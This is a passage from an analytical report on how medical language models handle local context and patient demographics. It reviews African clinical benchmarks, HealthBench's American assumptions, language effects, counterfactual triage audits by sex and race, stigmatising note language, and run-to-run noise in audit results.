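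They scored each model by how closely its spread of answers, P, matched a group's real answers, Q. With M as the average of the two, the score is

1 − √[ ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ],

where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the two never chose the same option. GPT-5 scored only 0.32 for Lebanese women over 50. When Gao and colleagues told it to answer as such a woman, its score rose to 0.66. The model evidently knew a good deal about how these women think but hadn't used it.

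All four models also matched university graduates better than people with less education. With English prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.65 for graduates and 0.58 for others. Three of the four matched internet users better than non-users, as expected of models trained on internet data.

A model can score low even when it agrees with most of a population, because the models gave their most common answer to each question more than 80% of the time on average, while real populations are divided. In one test, Qwen 3 chose higher health spending every time and 60% of Chinese respondents agreed, which gives a score of about 0.51 by the formula above. The scores therefore partly reflect the same lack of variety that makes models write nearly every arthritis patient as a woman. The paper also gives May 2024 as the date the models were accessed, which is presumably a mistake because GPT-5 came out more than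 a year later.

Naming the country in the query doesn't always work. OpenEvidence missed malaria in the feverish Kenyan child even though the query named Kenya. Its underlying model surely had the information that malaria occurs in Kenya, but the American papers the tool retrieved probably overrode it.

### Tests from African clinics and medical schools

Most medical benchmarks for language models come from licensing exams, especially the American one. Researchers in Africa have built several alternatives. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains exam questions and patients' questions from across the continent, and its contributors were told to use only African sources. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about typical patients that community health workers in Rwanda recorded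 for the study. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) uses vignettes collected from Kenyan nurses. Gabriel and colleagues generated vignettes with software, using statistics from 1,200 visits to Nigerian health centres.

| Test | Who wrote the questions | Size | Best model | Its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
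| Olatunji and colleagues | 621 contributors, 16 countries | 15,275 questions, about 4,000 of them multiple-choice | GPT-4o | 79% of expert multiple-choice questions |
| Rutunda and colleagues | 101 community health workers, Rwanda | 5,609 questions, 506 of them in the final ratings | Gemini 2 Flash | 4.49 out of 5 |
| Mwaniki and colleagues | 145 nurses, Kenya | 5,107 vignettes, 507 of them sampled for rating | o3 | 4.86 out of 5 for fit with local conditions |
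| Gabriel and colleagues | Software, Nigeria | 200 vignettes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% correct triage |

GPT-4o scored 8.9 points lower on the African exam questions than on American ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.6 points lower. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the models learned mainly from Western medical data. They say such data would miss, for example, that a skin lesion has a different colour on dark skin, that many cancer patients first see a doctor much later than in the West, and that treatment depends on which drugs and machines are available.

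But the gap is weak evidence of missing local knowledge, because the two exams may differ in difficulty. The models did better on questions that named an African place than on the other expert questions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if local content were the problem. Trainees wrote most of the questions with place names, and their questions may have been easier. Many of the other questions could appear in an exam anywhere. One published example describes a woman with muscle weakness and HIV, and the answer, polymyositis, would be the same in Boston. The models also did worse in infectious diseases, paediatrics and obstetrics than in fields such as rheumatology, which is more worrying because poor countries need those three specialties most.

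In Rwanda and Kenya, the models scored much higher than local clinicians. Six Kenyan family doctors rated answers without knowing whether a clinician or a model had written them. For following guidelines, the clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the five models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The models also scored well on regional, cultural and resource-specific factors, where o3 averaged 4.86 and the clinicians 4.33. They could not have scored this well without basic knowledge of Kenyan medicine.

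The Kenyan result doesn't measure the default, though, because the prompt told each model to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and use local guidelines. It measures N in the formula above and leaves H unknown. The comparison with clinicians is also uneven. More than half of the 51 clinicians had less than a year's experience. The clinicians wrote about 100 words per answer, as they would to a nurse who knows the basics, while the models' typical answers ran from 377 to 1,015 words. The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.55, depending on what they were rating and whose answer it was, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

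The Nigerian test is closest to the case of the feverish child. Each model had to choose between emergency referral, same-day referral and treatment at the clinic. None of the six chose clinic treatment for an emergency case, which Gabriel and colleagues call a perfect safety score. But half of the 200 cases were emergencies, so a program that always answered "emergency" would also have a perfect safety score and would get 50% of the cases right, more than two of the Llama models (43% and 39%). Two other models also have perfect safety scores, although they almost never answered in the required format.

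Some of the answers counted as errors may be good medicine. One of the researchers set all the correct answers, without a panel of doctors, and chose same-day referral for every case of ordinary pneumonia. The WHO guidance lets a clinic treat a young child with ordinary pneumonia on the spot, so a model could lose marks for following it. The statistics came from a company's clinical software, which runs on Claude, and the company's founder helped design the test.

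Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, propose building benchmark questions directly from Kenya's national guidelines. Anyone could then check a disputed answer against the published guidelines, although the questions would repeat any mistakes in them.

### HealthBench and its own defaults

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test meant to cover the whole world. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that one of the benchmark's seven themes, global health, tests whether a model adapts its advice to local diseases, resources and norms.

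Each conversation has its own list of criteria, worth between −10 and +10 points each. A second model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

points for all criteria met / total of the positive points,

with negative results counted as zero. If a list offers 5 points for practical advice and 5 for naming an American law, an answer with excellent practical advice and no American law gets half marks.

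In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a chatbot about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai, on 330 HealthBench questions. It answered 244 of them and scored poorly, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly. Some of the criteria assumed an American setting. When asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, the chatbot said that India doesn't prohibit it and suggested using a shawl for privacy, but the criteria required American laws. When a pregnant woman asked which fish were safe, it recommended rohu, katla and other fish common in India, but the criteria required a list from the American market. When asked what a contraceptive coil costs, it gave Indian prices and mentioned that government hospitals fit them free, but the criteria required American insurance rules and a price in dollars.

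These examples show that a test can share the default it is supposed to detect. Training a model to score well on such criteria would strengthen that default. But HealthBench's criteria are partly defensible here. The woman who asked about breastfeeding didn't name a country, and ChatGPT can't safely assume she is in India, as a chatbot built for Mumbai could. The criteria also included explaining that laws differ between countries.

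Dey and colleagues also defend a chatbot answer that deserved its low mark. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, cried every day and wanted medicine, perhaps herbal. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. Under HealthBench's criteria, the answer should have given examples of antidepressants, such as sertraline. The researchers object that these drugs aren't available in India without a prescription, but the same is true in America, and Indian doctors can prescribe sertraline. Any good reasons for a chatbot not to suggest prescription drugs apply equally in both countries. Local fit can become an excuse for a weaker answer, and the reviewers who judged it here also helped write the study, which they carried out with the chatbot's developer.

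A Japanese team checked all 5,000 HealthBench conversations against medical practice in Japan. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) reports that many work unchanged, such as advice on vaccinations before travel. Others need editing because they involve diseases that are rare in Japan, such as cystic fibrosis, or require a suicide hotline number from the United States or Russia. Defaulting to Western practice can therefore mislead people even in a rich country with excellent hospitals.

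### Asking in another language

*Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* (Han, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same questions in different languages. The researchers took 442 questions from American and Chinese licensing exams and used GPT-4o to translate them into four other languages. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. Compared with the original English and Chinese, average accuracy fell by 10.3% in Arabic, 7.2% in Bengali, 4.6% in Hindi and 0.7% in Portuguese.

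The amount of text in each language doesn't predict the order of the accuracy losses, although the usual explanation is that models have seen less text in these languages. ROOTS, an open multilingual corpus that the researchers use as a guide, has three times as much Arabic as Hindi, yet accuracy fell more than twice as far in Arabic. Portuguese has only slightly more text than Arabic, but its accuracy barely fell. Han and colleagues suggest that Portuguese benefits from its similarity to Spanish and French, which have plenty of text. GPT-4o may also have translated the questions worse for some languages than others, introducing errors that affected the models' answers. GPT-3.5 is a 2022 model that few people still use, so averages that include it probably overstate the problem.

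Exam questions also test language separately from local knowledge. A model apparently interprets a Brazilian's Portuguese about as well as an American's English, but the test can't show whether its answers follow Brazilian guidelines.

In Rwanda, the models' ratings (out of 5) were 0.15 points lower for questions in Kinyarwanda than for questions in English, but still higher than the clinicians'. The questions differed between the two languages, so some of this small gap could be due to chance. One model, Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. The others needed about 30% more tokens per answer than in English, because the software that divides text into tokens splits unfamiliar words into more pieces. Each answer therefore cost about a quarter more, but still less than half a US cent.

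The English results in Rwanda also depended on linguists. The health workers spoke their questions in Kinyarwanda, software transcribed them, and the linguists corrected and translated the text. In a real clinic, a health worker with a phone would have to rely on the software alone.

The language of a question can also indicate where the user lives. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 matched Chinese attitudes much better when asked in Chinese (0.60) than in English (0.47), whereas GPT-5's match with American attitudes hardly changed between the two languages. A question in Kinyarwanda almost certainly comes from Rwanda or a neighbouring country, so the model should consider malaria even if the user doesn't mention a location. English, French, Arabic and Spanish are much weaker clues to where someone lives. A Nigerian nurse who writes in good English may therefore get more American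 advice than a Rwandan colleague who writes in Kinyarwanda, even though the model works better in English.

### When the local standard reflects scarcity

Some local differences in care exist because patients have different needs. For example, a child in a malaria area needs a malaria test that a child in Ohio doesn't. Other differences exist because the care patients need is unaffordable. The best treatment for a two-year-old with dangerously low oxygen is oxygen and injected antibiotics in a hospital, whether the child lives in Ohio or rural Kenya, but a rural clinic may have only tablets.

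A model that recommends only the hospital treatment matches the child's needs, but its advice may be useless. Mwaniki and colleagues similarly note that clinicians constantly adapt to which medicines are in stock and what patients can pay, so the clinicians' lower ratings in their results may partly reflect sensible choices that the raters didn't reward.

Recommending only what the clinic has is practical, but it requires the model to guess what that is. A model that assumes a clinic is poorly stocked because it is in Kenya will be wrong about the large hospitals in Nairobi, and it could discourage a family from making a journey they could manage for better treatment. It would also be biased by the definition in this report's first section, because two children with the same illness have the same clinical needs, whatever their clinics stock. If models and guidelines stop mentioning the better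 treatment, health workers may also stop asking for it.

Giving both is usually best, as an invented example shows. Suppose 98% of children with this illness survive if they reach the hospital, 94% if they get the clinic's treatment, and 80% if they get neither. Suppose also that six in ten families can make the journey.

| Advice | Calculation | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 80% | 90.8% |
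| Clinic only | 94% | 94% |
| Hospital if possible, otherwise the clinic's treatment | 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 94% | 96.4% |

Advising only the hospital leads to higher survival than advising only the clinic's treatment if more than 78% of families can reach the hospital. Giving both options is better than giving only one as long as some families can make the journey and some can't. The main risk is that a family that could have travelled will settle for the clinic because the model's advice made it sound good enough. Even if every family did so, survival would fall only to 94%, the same as if the model had not mentioned the hospital.

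A model should start with what the health worker can do now, then name the better treatment and where to get it. WHO guidance uses this order for severe illness, telling the health worker to give the first doses at the clinic and then send the child to hospital. The answer should be brief, because a nurse with a sick child in front of her has no time to read 1,000 words. If the model doesn't know what the clinic has, it can ask. When costs matter, it can state prices instead of guessing what the patient can afford, as Myna Bolo did for the contraceptive coil.

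This approach works less well when scarcity affects the whole health system. If a district has one ambulance, sending it for a child who could have recovered at the clinic may leave another child without it. National guidelines sometimes restrict referrals or expensive drugs for this reason, and a model advising one family at a time has no information about who else is waiting. The model should follow such a rule when advising a health worker who has to decide which patient gets the ambulance. But if a parent asks what the best treatment is, the model should name it and explain why the clinic may not offer it.

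### What newer models have fixed

OpenAI's own tests show the largest improvement. On the global health part of HealthBench, using only criteria that at least two doctors endorsed, OpenAI reports that GPT-4o failed to adjust to the local context in 13.7% of cases, o3 in 6.2%, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 in 0.0%. The faster version of GPT-5, which answers without extended reasoning, still failed in 5.3%. These criteria are more general than the lists that penalised Myna Bolo, so the American assumptions in those lists probably don't explain the improvement. The 0.0% failure rate means only that the reasoning version met these criteria, and it could still give the wrong dose of a malaria drug.

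Scores on the African exam questions have risen too. In August 2025, nine months after GPT-4o's 79%, the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) reported a top score of 85.7% among ten models. The two studies may not have used exactly the same questions. Models released in 2026 probably score higher still.

A model can follow local guidelines and still give harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* reviews 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used such a tool in 2024. Gabriel and colleagues report that the tool's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but that 7.8% of its recommendations were actively harmful. Researchers have since run a randomised trial of a tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, which provides evidence on patient outcomes.

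Whether models default to Western practice when no country is named remains largely untested. The Kenyan and Nigerian studies specified which country's guidelines the models should use, and Gao and colleagues compared prompts with and without a described person only for GPT-5, and only on attitudes. A better test would take little work, since the Kenyan vignettes are public. Researchers could run them on current models with the country named, with only a hint of it, and with neither, and count how often each model mentions malaria, asks where the patient is, or recommends a test that the clinic doesn't have.

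Progress has also been slower for the models that poor clinics could run themselves. Among the models from 2024 and earlier in AfriMed-QA, the best large ones scored above 75%, while those with fewer than 10 billion parameters mostly scored between 40% and 60%. Small models specialised in medicine did worse than general ones of the same size. In the Nigerian test, Llama 3.1 8B got 39% of cases right. Gabriel and colleagues note that a model of about this size could run on a local server or a cheap phone in a health centre without reliable internet.

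## Changing only the patient's description: counterfactual audits

A counterfactual audit is a simple test of whether a model treats two groups differently. The auditor gives the model the same case twice and changes only the patient's group. Anyone who can prompt the model can run one, without access to its parameters or to records of real patients' outcomes.

### How the test works

Suppose an auditor has the notes on a 59-year-old woman with chest pain, including her pulse, blood pressure, medical history and medicines. The auditor copies the notes, changes "female" to "male" and leaves everything else alone. The model then gets each version separately, with the same instructions, and rates how urgent it is. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index for this, a scale from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (needs no tests or procedures). The auditor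 does the same for hundreds or thousands of cases and counts how often the two answers differ:

flip rate = pairs with different answers / all pairs.

The flip rate doesn't show which group the changes favour. For that, the auditor subtracts one rating from the other in each of the n pairs and takes the average:

signed difference = (1/n) Σ (rating of the female version − rating of the male version).

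Higher ratings mean less urgent, so a positive signed difference means that the model rates women as less urgent than men. If a model changes its rating by one level in 12 of 100 pairs, its flip rate is 12%. The signed difference is 0 if six of those changes make the woman less urgent and six make the man less urgent, and 0.12 if all twelve make the woman less urgent.

Some audits vary several patient attributes at once. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, the study of Chinese models, also tested diagnosis and treatment on 19 cases. It varied the patient's sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education, income and insurance, with two options for each, giving 32 versions of every case.

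A counterfactual audit changes only the label on a patient's record, for example from "woman" to "man", and measures how the model responds. Despite its name, the test doesn't show how the visit would have gone if the patient had been someone else. If a woman with chest pain had been a man, he might have described the pain differently, taken other medicines or come to hospital sooner, and the nurse might have written down a higher pain score. Because the audit keeps the rest of the woman's record, it misses any bias that entered when somebody wrote it.

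### The largest audit

The largest audit of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier preprint of the study with 500 cases and 23 groups, Omar, Soffer and colleagues asked four questions about each patient:

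1. Is the case urgent?
2. Which tests does the patient need, from none up to a CT or MRI scan?
3. Where should treatment take place: at home, under observation, on a ward or in intensive care?
4. Does the patient need a mental health assessment?

The researchers compared each labelled version with a control that gave the patient's age but no social details. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* summarises the direction of the final results, and the preprint gives examples of their size in individual models.

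| Group | Direction in the 2025 study | Examples from the preprint, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | More urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health assessments | Llama 3.1 70B: urgency score 2.7% higher |
| Unhoused patients | The same | GPT-4o: mental health score 73.3% higher; Phi-3.5-mini: treatment score 13.6% higher |
| LGBTQIA+ patients | The same | GPT-4o: mental health score 40.6% higher for transgender men; Qwen2-72B: 36.4% higher for bisexual patients |
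| High-income patients | More CT and MRI scans | Qwen2-72B: testing score 7.4% higher |
| Low-income patients | More often no further tests | A small decrease across the nine models |

The labels had a much larger effect on mental health referrals than on triage. Across all nine models in the preprint, labeling a patient as Black, unhoused, Native American or transgender raised the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 cases.

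*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, reports that the models in the final study recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. The study's own abstract instead compares the models' recommendations with how often an assessment was clinically indicated. That is the more serious finding, because it means the models were wrong about these patients as well as inconsistent between groups.

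In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, the same four questions about 500 cases. They found no improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures.

### When more care is a harm

Most of these differences give marginalised patients more care. Unnecessary care can harm patients, even if it may seem to correct a history of neglect. Invasive procedures can cause bleeding and infection. A gay man with a broken wrist who is told to see a psychiatrist may reasonably decide not to come back. If a patient has chest pain, a note recommending a psychiatric assessment could lead a doctor to blame anxiety and stop looking for a heart problem.

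Marking a patient as urgent unnecessarily also makes other patients wait longer, and it can eventually hurt the group it seems to favour. Suppose a model marks 20 in every 100 patients in one group as urgent, but only 10 of those 20 are. Half of its warnings about that group are then false, and nurses who notice this may start to ignore the true ones.

Some of the extra care may be right, however. A doctor can send a patient with mild pneumonia home to rest, but a night on the ward may be better for an unhoused patient, so a model that recommends admission more often for unhoused patients isn't necessarily biased. Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people, which might justify asking them about mood more often, but it's harder to see why it would justify a full mental health assessment of someone with a sprained ankle.

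The income results are just as ambiguous. Either the models failed to recommend scans that poorer patients needed, or they recommended scans that richer patients didn't need, which would expose them to unnecessary radiation and false alarms.

### Swapping men and women in triage

*EQUITRIAGE* tested sex alone, on more cases. Young and Matthews, who also ran the pain audit in this report's first section, took 9,368 cases from a Boston hospital's emergency records. The records contain no names, so the researchers gave each patient a first name that fitted the recorded sex and race. They then made a second version of each case, changing the sex and choosing a name common among people of that sex and the same race. They excluded 22 cases that would make no sense after the swap, such as prostate complaints, leaving 9,346 pairs.

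All five models changed their rating in more than 5% of pairs, the threshold that Young and Matthews set in advance. The table splits each flip rate by direction, using the ratios they report.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 |
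| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 |

Nemotron has by far the highest flip rate, but its changes favour men and women almost equally. DeepSeek flips about a quarter as often but has the largest gap. Much of Nemotron's flip rate is probably random, because its ratings differed even more often when Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex, which made the two versions identical. Random changes should favour men and women about equally, so the gap is better evidence of bias than the flip rate. The gaps for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral are small enough to be due to chance.

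The difference was much larger for chest pain than on average. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 chest pain pairs and the man as less urgent in only 10. Gemini's ratio was nearly five to one. Delay is especially dangerous in these cases because the patient may be having a heart attack.

Gemini's bias also grew with the patient's age. Among patients aged 18 to 44, it rated the man as less urgent slightly more often than the woman. Among those over 65, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. By contrast, in the human data that Young and Matthews cite, women under 50 in hospital with a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die as men of the same age, and the gap narrowed in older patients. Deaths aren't directly comparable to triage ratings, but a model that had simply learned this pattern would probably treat young women worst.

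Young and Matthews also tried to separate the effect of the patient's sex from that of the name. When they changed only the sex, so that Keisha became a man called Keisha, DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent 1.57 times as often as it rated the male version less urgent. When they changed the name as well, the ratio rose to 2.15. Replacing one woman's name with another made no consistent difference. So a woman's name seems to strengthen the effect of the word "female" but have little effect on its own.

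The same experiment on Gemini is harder to interpret. Replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" changed 18.5% of its ratings, more than changing both the name and the sex did. Young and Matthews ran these extra tests through a different online service from the main one, and they warn that this may affect the comparison. The switch may well have caused many of the changes in ratings.

### Exam questions, combined identities and children

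Several other audits apply the same design to different cases. *FairMedQA* (2025) uses medical exam questions, which have official answers, so if a model answers correctly for one patient and wrongly for another, the auditor knows which answer was the mistake. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also use exam questions, but count every change of answer, whether right or wrong. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, look at sex and race together in adult triage. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, test models that a children's hospital could run on its own computers.

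| Audit | Cases | What changes | Measure or main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairMedQA* | Medical exam questions | The patient's description | Gap in accuracy between groups |
| Deb Purkayastha and colleagues | 150 American exam questions, 6 models | Sex and race, in an added opening phrase | 20.3% of 5,400 answers changed |
| Lee and colleagues | About 190 adult emergency patients, 7 models | 2 sexes × 6 racial groups | Up to 0.66 of a triage level between groups |
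| Aljohani and colleagues | 352 children's emergency visits, 9 models after one exclusion | One added line about the family or the visit | 5.3% to 41.2% of ratings changed, depending on the model |

The 20.3% figure probably overstates the effect of race and sex. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of each question, even when it contradicted what followed. In one case, a 45-year-old White man "presents with a 25-year-old woman" who has double vision, and the model changed its answer. That wording might confuse a careful doctor too. The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed by chance. The rates they report for individual models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%, so they must measure something other than the share of all answers that changed.

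Lee and colleagues found the largest gap in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average rating of 2.38 and White men 3.05, so the women would be seen sooner. The figures show White men rated least urgent in only three of the seven models, including one tie, although the researchers write that this happened in every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated White men as the second most urgent of the twelve groups, and neither it nor o3-mini showed any significant difference by sex or race.

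The gaps in the other five models mostly favour groups that tend to get worse care in real hospitals. Lee and colleagues suspect that alignment training caused this. That explanation would fit Young and Matthews's point that explicit labels can trigger a guarded response.

Aljohani and colleagues tested whether models changed their ratings when the notes mentioned circumstances such as insurance, housing or the family's language. Their prompt told the models to ignore these details unless they changed the clinical urgency, but the ratings still shifted. The most consistent model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the team had fine-tuned on triage cases. It changed 5.3% of its ratings, compared with 16.0% before fine-tuning. Larger models and models specialised in medicine were often worse. The rates for some types of detail were even higher than the overall rates. For example, MedGemma-27B-Text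 changed 72% of its ratings when the added line concerned race or language.

A model could get a perfect flip rate by never changing its answer. To rule this out, Aljohani and colleagues also added details that should change the answer. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case, and when they added that the child was in severe pain, it did so in 90% of cases. Few audits include such a check, though it would be easy to add.

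The size of the gap also depends on which notes are compared. In their tests before fine-tuning, Qwen rated children as more urgent in 15.6% of cases when the added line mentioned unstable housing, and as less urgent in 18.2% when it said the child had a stable home. So the gap between unhoused and housed children is wider than the gap between unhoused children and those whose notes don't mention housing. Omar and colleagues compared against notes that left out such details, so their results may understate some differences between groups.

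### Cues that don't name a group

Real notes often contain little direct information about a patient's race or sexuality but many indirect cues, such as stigmatising language, which casts doubt on, blames or belittles the patient. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this language on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

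Researchers wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (long-term widespread pain), then replaced up to 21 phrases to create a second version. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note "is insisting" that his pain is 10/10 in the other version. For each condition, the model chose one of four treatment plans, which the researchers scored from 0 for the least care to 100 for the most.

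All nine models tended to recommend less care when the notes contained stigmatising language. Even a single phrase shifted the decisions, and more phrases shifted them further. Phrases expressing doubt had the largest effect of the three types. Fibromyalgia was the most affected of the four conditions, perhaps because no blood test or scan can confirm it, which leaves the model little else to go on. Huang and colleagues also varied the patient's name, age, sex and race, but these had far smaller effects than the language. A model could therefore pass an audit that changes only the patient's identity and still give worse advice about patients whom doctors distrust. As with understated pain scores, Black patients would be worse off as a group if doctors wrote such phrases about them more often.

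Two features of the study weaken this result. First, some replacements change the facts as well as the tone. "Sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" becomes "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", which describes a more serious problem with an opioid. Similarly, an examination "limited by discomfort" becomes one with "poor effort", a difference a doctor would want to know about. Second, the scoring treats more care as better. For sickle cell pain, the top score goes to a 4 mg injection of hydromorphone, a dose that could be dangerous for someone who isn't used to opioids. For knee pain, it goes to both ordering an MRI scan and referring the patient to a surgeon. A model that recommended less care may sometimes have given the better answer. The recommendations shifted in the same direction across nine models and four conditions, which still suggests that the wording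 matters, but the study can't show how many of the changed recommendations were worse.

Details about a patient's life can also stand in for their social group. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, wrote favourable and unfavourable sentences about 32 such details, including insurance, missed appointments and distance from the hospital. GPT-4o mini rated 220 emergency visits with each sentence added and with none. The favourable and unfavourable versions led to significantly different ratings for three-quarters of the details. Sometimes both versions shifted the rating in the same direction, as if the model were reacting to the topic rather than to whether the detail was favourable.

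Some of Zhang's sentences contain real medical information. A patient who left hospital within the past two weeks may well be at greater risk. But a detail can be medically reasonable and still produce a gap between groups. GPT-4o mini treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, and in the Boston records, White patients were more likely to come by ambulance than Black patients who were equally ill. The resulting gap depends on both facts:

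gap between groups = (share with the detail in group A − share in group B) × effect of the detail.

As a made-up example, if 40% of White patients and 30% of equally ill Black patients arrive by ambulance, and arriving by ambulance makes the model's rating 0.2 levels more urgent, the model will rate White patients 0.02 levels more urgent on average. That gap is small, but a model could pick up dozens of such details from a full record, and many of them might shift its ratings in the same direction.

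When patients write to a chatbot themselves, their writing style is another cue. In a 2025 study, Gourabathina and colleagues found that typing errors, extra spaces and uncertain or dramatic wording made models more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home. This could affect people with little schooling, people writing in a second language and anxious people, even if they never describe themselves that way.

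It's difficult to change a message's tone without changing its meaning. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains 800 clinical texts, including patients' questions from an online forum. To create some of them, the researchers had a small language model rewrite messages to make the patient "sound more unsure" or "more expressive". But a patient who is unsure when the pain started gives the doctor less information than one who knows, and a patient may use strong language because the pain is severe. Typing errors are a cleaner test because they rarely carry information about the illness. The dataset also includes human readers' decisions, so researchers can check whether people respond to tone the same way models do.

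### Which answer was wrong?

The flip rate doesn't show whether a difference in ratings is an error, or which patient was rated wrongly. Suppose a model gives a woman with chest pain a rating of 3 and a man with the same notes a 2, where a lower number means more urgent. The model has underestimated the danger to the woman if both should be rated 2, or overestimated the danger to the man if both should be rated 3. Both ratings could also be right, if men with these symptoms really are at higher risk.

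A flip rate sets a lower limit on a model's error rate if both versions of each case should get the same answer. Every flip then includes at least one wrong answer out of two, so the error rate is at least half the flip rate. For DeepSeek in EQUITRIAGE, that minimum is 6% of its ratings. The flip rate sets no upper limit, because a model that gives both versions the same wrong answer never flips. DeepSeek matched the hospital nurses' rating in only 36.4% of cases, so its response to the patient's sex can't explain most of its disagreements with them.

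The nurses' ratings can't show which of a model's two ratings was right, because they may contain the same bias the audit is meant to detect. The models' ordinary mistakes also make the flips harder to interpret. Nurses gave the most urgent rating to 16.8% of the patients in EQUITRIAGE, while Gemini gave it to 1.6%, so when changing a patient's sex raised Gemini's rating to that level, the new rating may often have been the better one.

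*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) changes the sex and tone in patients' messages and compares the models' triage advice with that of physicians. Other researchers have used what later happened to real patients as the standard. Without such a standard, a developer who wants to close DeepSeek's gap in chest pain can't tell whether the model should rate women's cases as more urgent or men's as less urgent. Both changes would improve the audit result equally, but rating men's cases as less urgent could delay treatment for a man having a heart attack.

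## Telling bias from noise in an audit

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so part of any flip rate is noise, as it probably was for Nemotron in the EQUITRIAGE audit. The *instability floor* is how often a model's answer changes when it gets exactly the same prompt again. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for several models in *Instability Floors* and worked out how it relates to the flip rate.

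### Why the same prompt gets different answers

The software that runs a model normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, the answer will be "no" in about three runs out of ten. Small differences can grow when a model works in steps. If it orders a different blood test on a second run, it will choose a drug based on different results.

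Auditors can reduce the noise by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token, but some noise can remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Companies process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many arrive at once. If "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change the answer. At temperature zero, three of the four small models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer always repeated their decisions. The fourth, and a model they reached through a company's servers, still gave different decisions in 2% to 3% of comparisons.

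An audit at temperature zero can also mislead if the hospital uses a different setting. Suppose that at the hospital's setting, a model recommends a drug to men with probability 0.49 and to women with probability 0.51. It treats them almost alike, but at temperature zero it recommends the drug to every woman and no man. If the probabilities are instead 0.60 and 0.90, the model recommends the drug to everyone at temperature zero, and the audit misses a large disparity.

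### How large the floor is

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, on 16 invented cases. They ran each case ten times with the same patient description. In each run, the model made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. The researchers then compared every run with every other run of the same case.

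The model's decisions differed in 8.7% of these comparisons. This noise floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt didn't define a reason for caution, so some of that 17.9% may reflect a vague question. Most of the noise came from a few close calls. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

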